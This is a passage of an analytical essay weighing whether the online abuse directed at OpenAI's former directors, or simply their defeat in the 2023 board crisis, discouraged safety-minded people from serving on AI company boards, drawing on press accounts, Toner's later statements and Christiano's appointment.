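The directors' defeat can explain most of the change in how people talk about safety-minded boards. Even if nobody had insulted Toner or asked on television whether she was a Chinese agent, the staff could still have left for Microsoft and the directors would still have lost. Toner and McCauley would have had the same reasons to call for regulation. If the directors had won despite the abuse, few people would have called self-regulation an illusion.

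Commentators expected the defeat itself to do damage. During the crisis, IMD, a Swiss business school, warned in an article that the affair would make it harder for people to take concerns about AI safety seriously. The article quoted people online who called the board "hopelessly idealistic" and "embarrassingly inept". Those remarks are harsh, but they criticize the directors' performance, and people had reasons to criticize it.

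Abuse is more likely to have affected individual decisions. Someone considering a seat on a safety-minded board would want to know whether the board could achieve anything and how serving on it might harm them personally. The defeat made success look less likely, and the abuse made the potential harm look greater. Either could lead the same person to refuse, so even a clear shortage of willing candidates wouldn't show which had mattered more.

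People have publicly given reasons other than online abuse for refusing a board seat or keeping quiet, so their accounts are not direct evidence that the abuse deterred anyone. The women in AI who told WIRED they wouldn't join OpenAI's board feared being tokens. Toner has attributed her reticence to confidentiality and lawyers. Korbak et al. wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, but blamed the dismissals and how OpenAI had communicated about them.

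The nearest thing to evidence that the abuse deterred anyone is that Toner made her X account private during the crisis. Her reason isn't known, and she later gave interviews, wrote in The Economist and testified. People who refuse a board seat rarely announce it, and those put off by abuse may not want to draw more attention by mentioning it.

Christiano's decision to join OpenAI's board shows that the earlier board's defeat and hostility to effective altruists did not deter everyone. He joined two and a half years after government staff reportedly threatened to resign over his ties to the movement. But he was already well known in the field and thought the danger was urgent. A less prominent candidate might have decided differently. To find out whether others were deterred, researchers would have to interview people AI companies had approached about board seats, including those who declined,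 and ask for their reasons before mentioning abuse.
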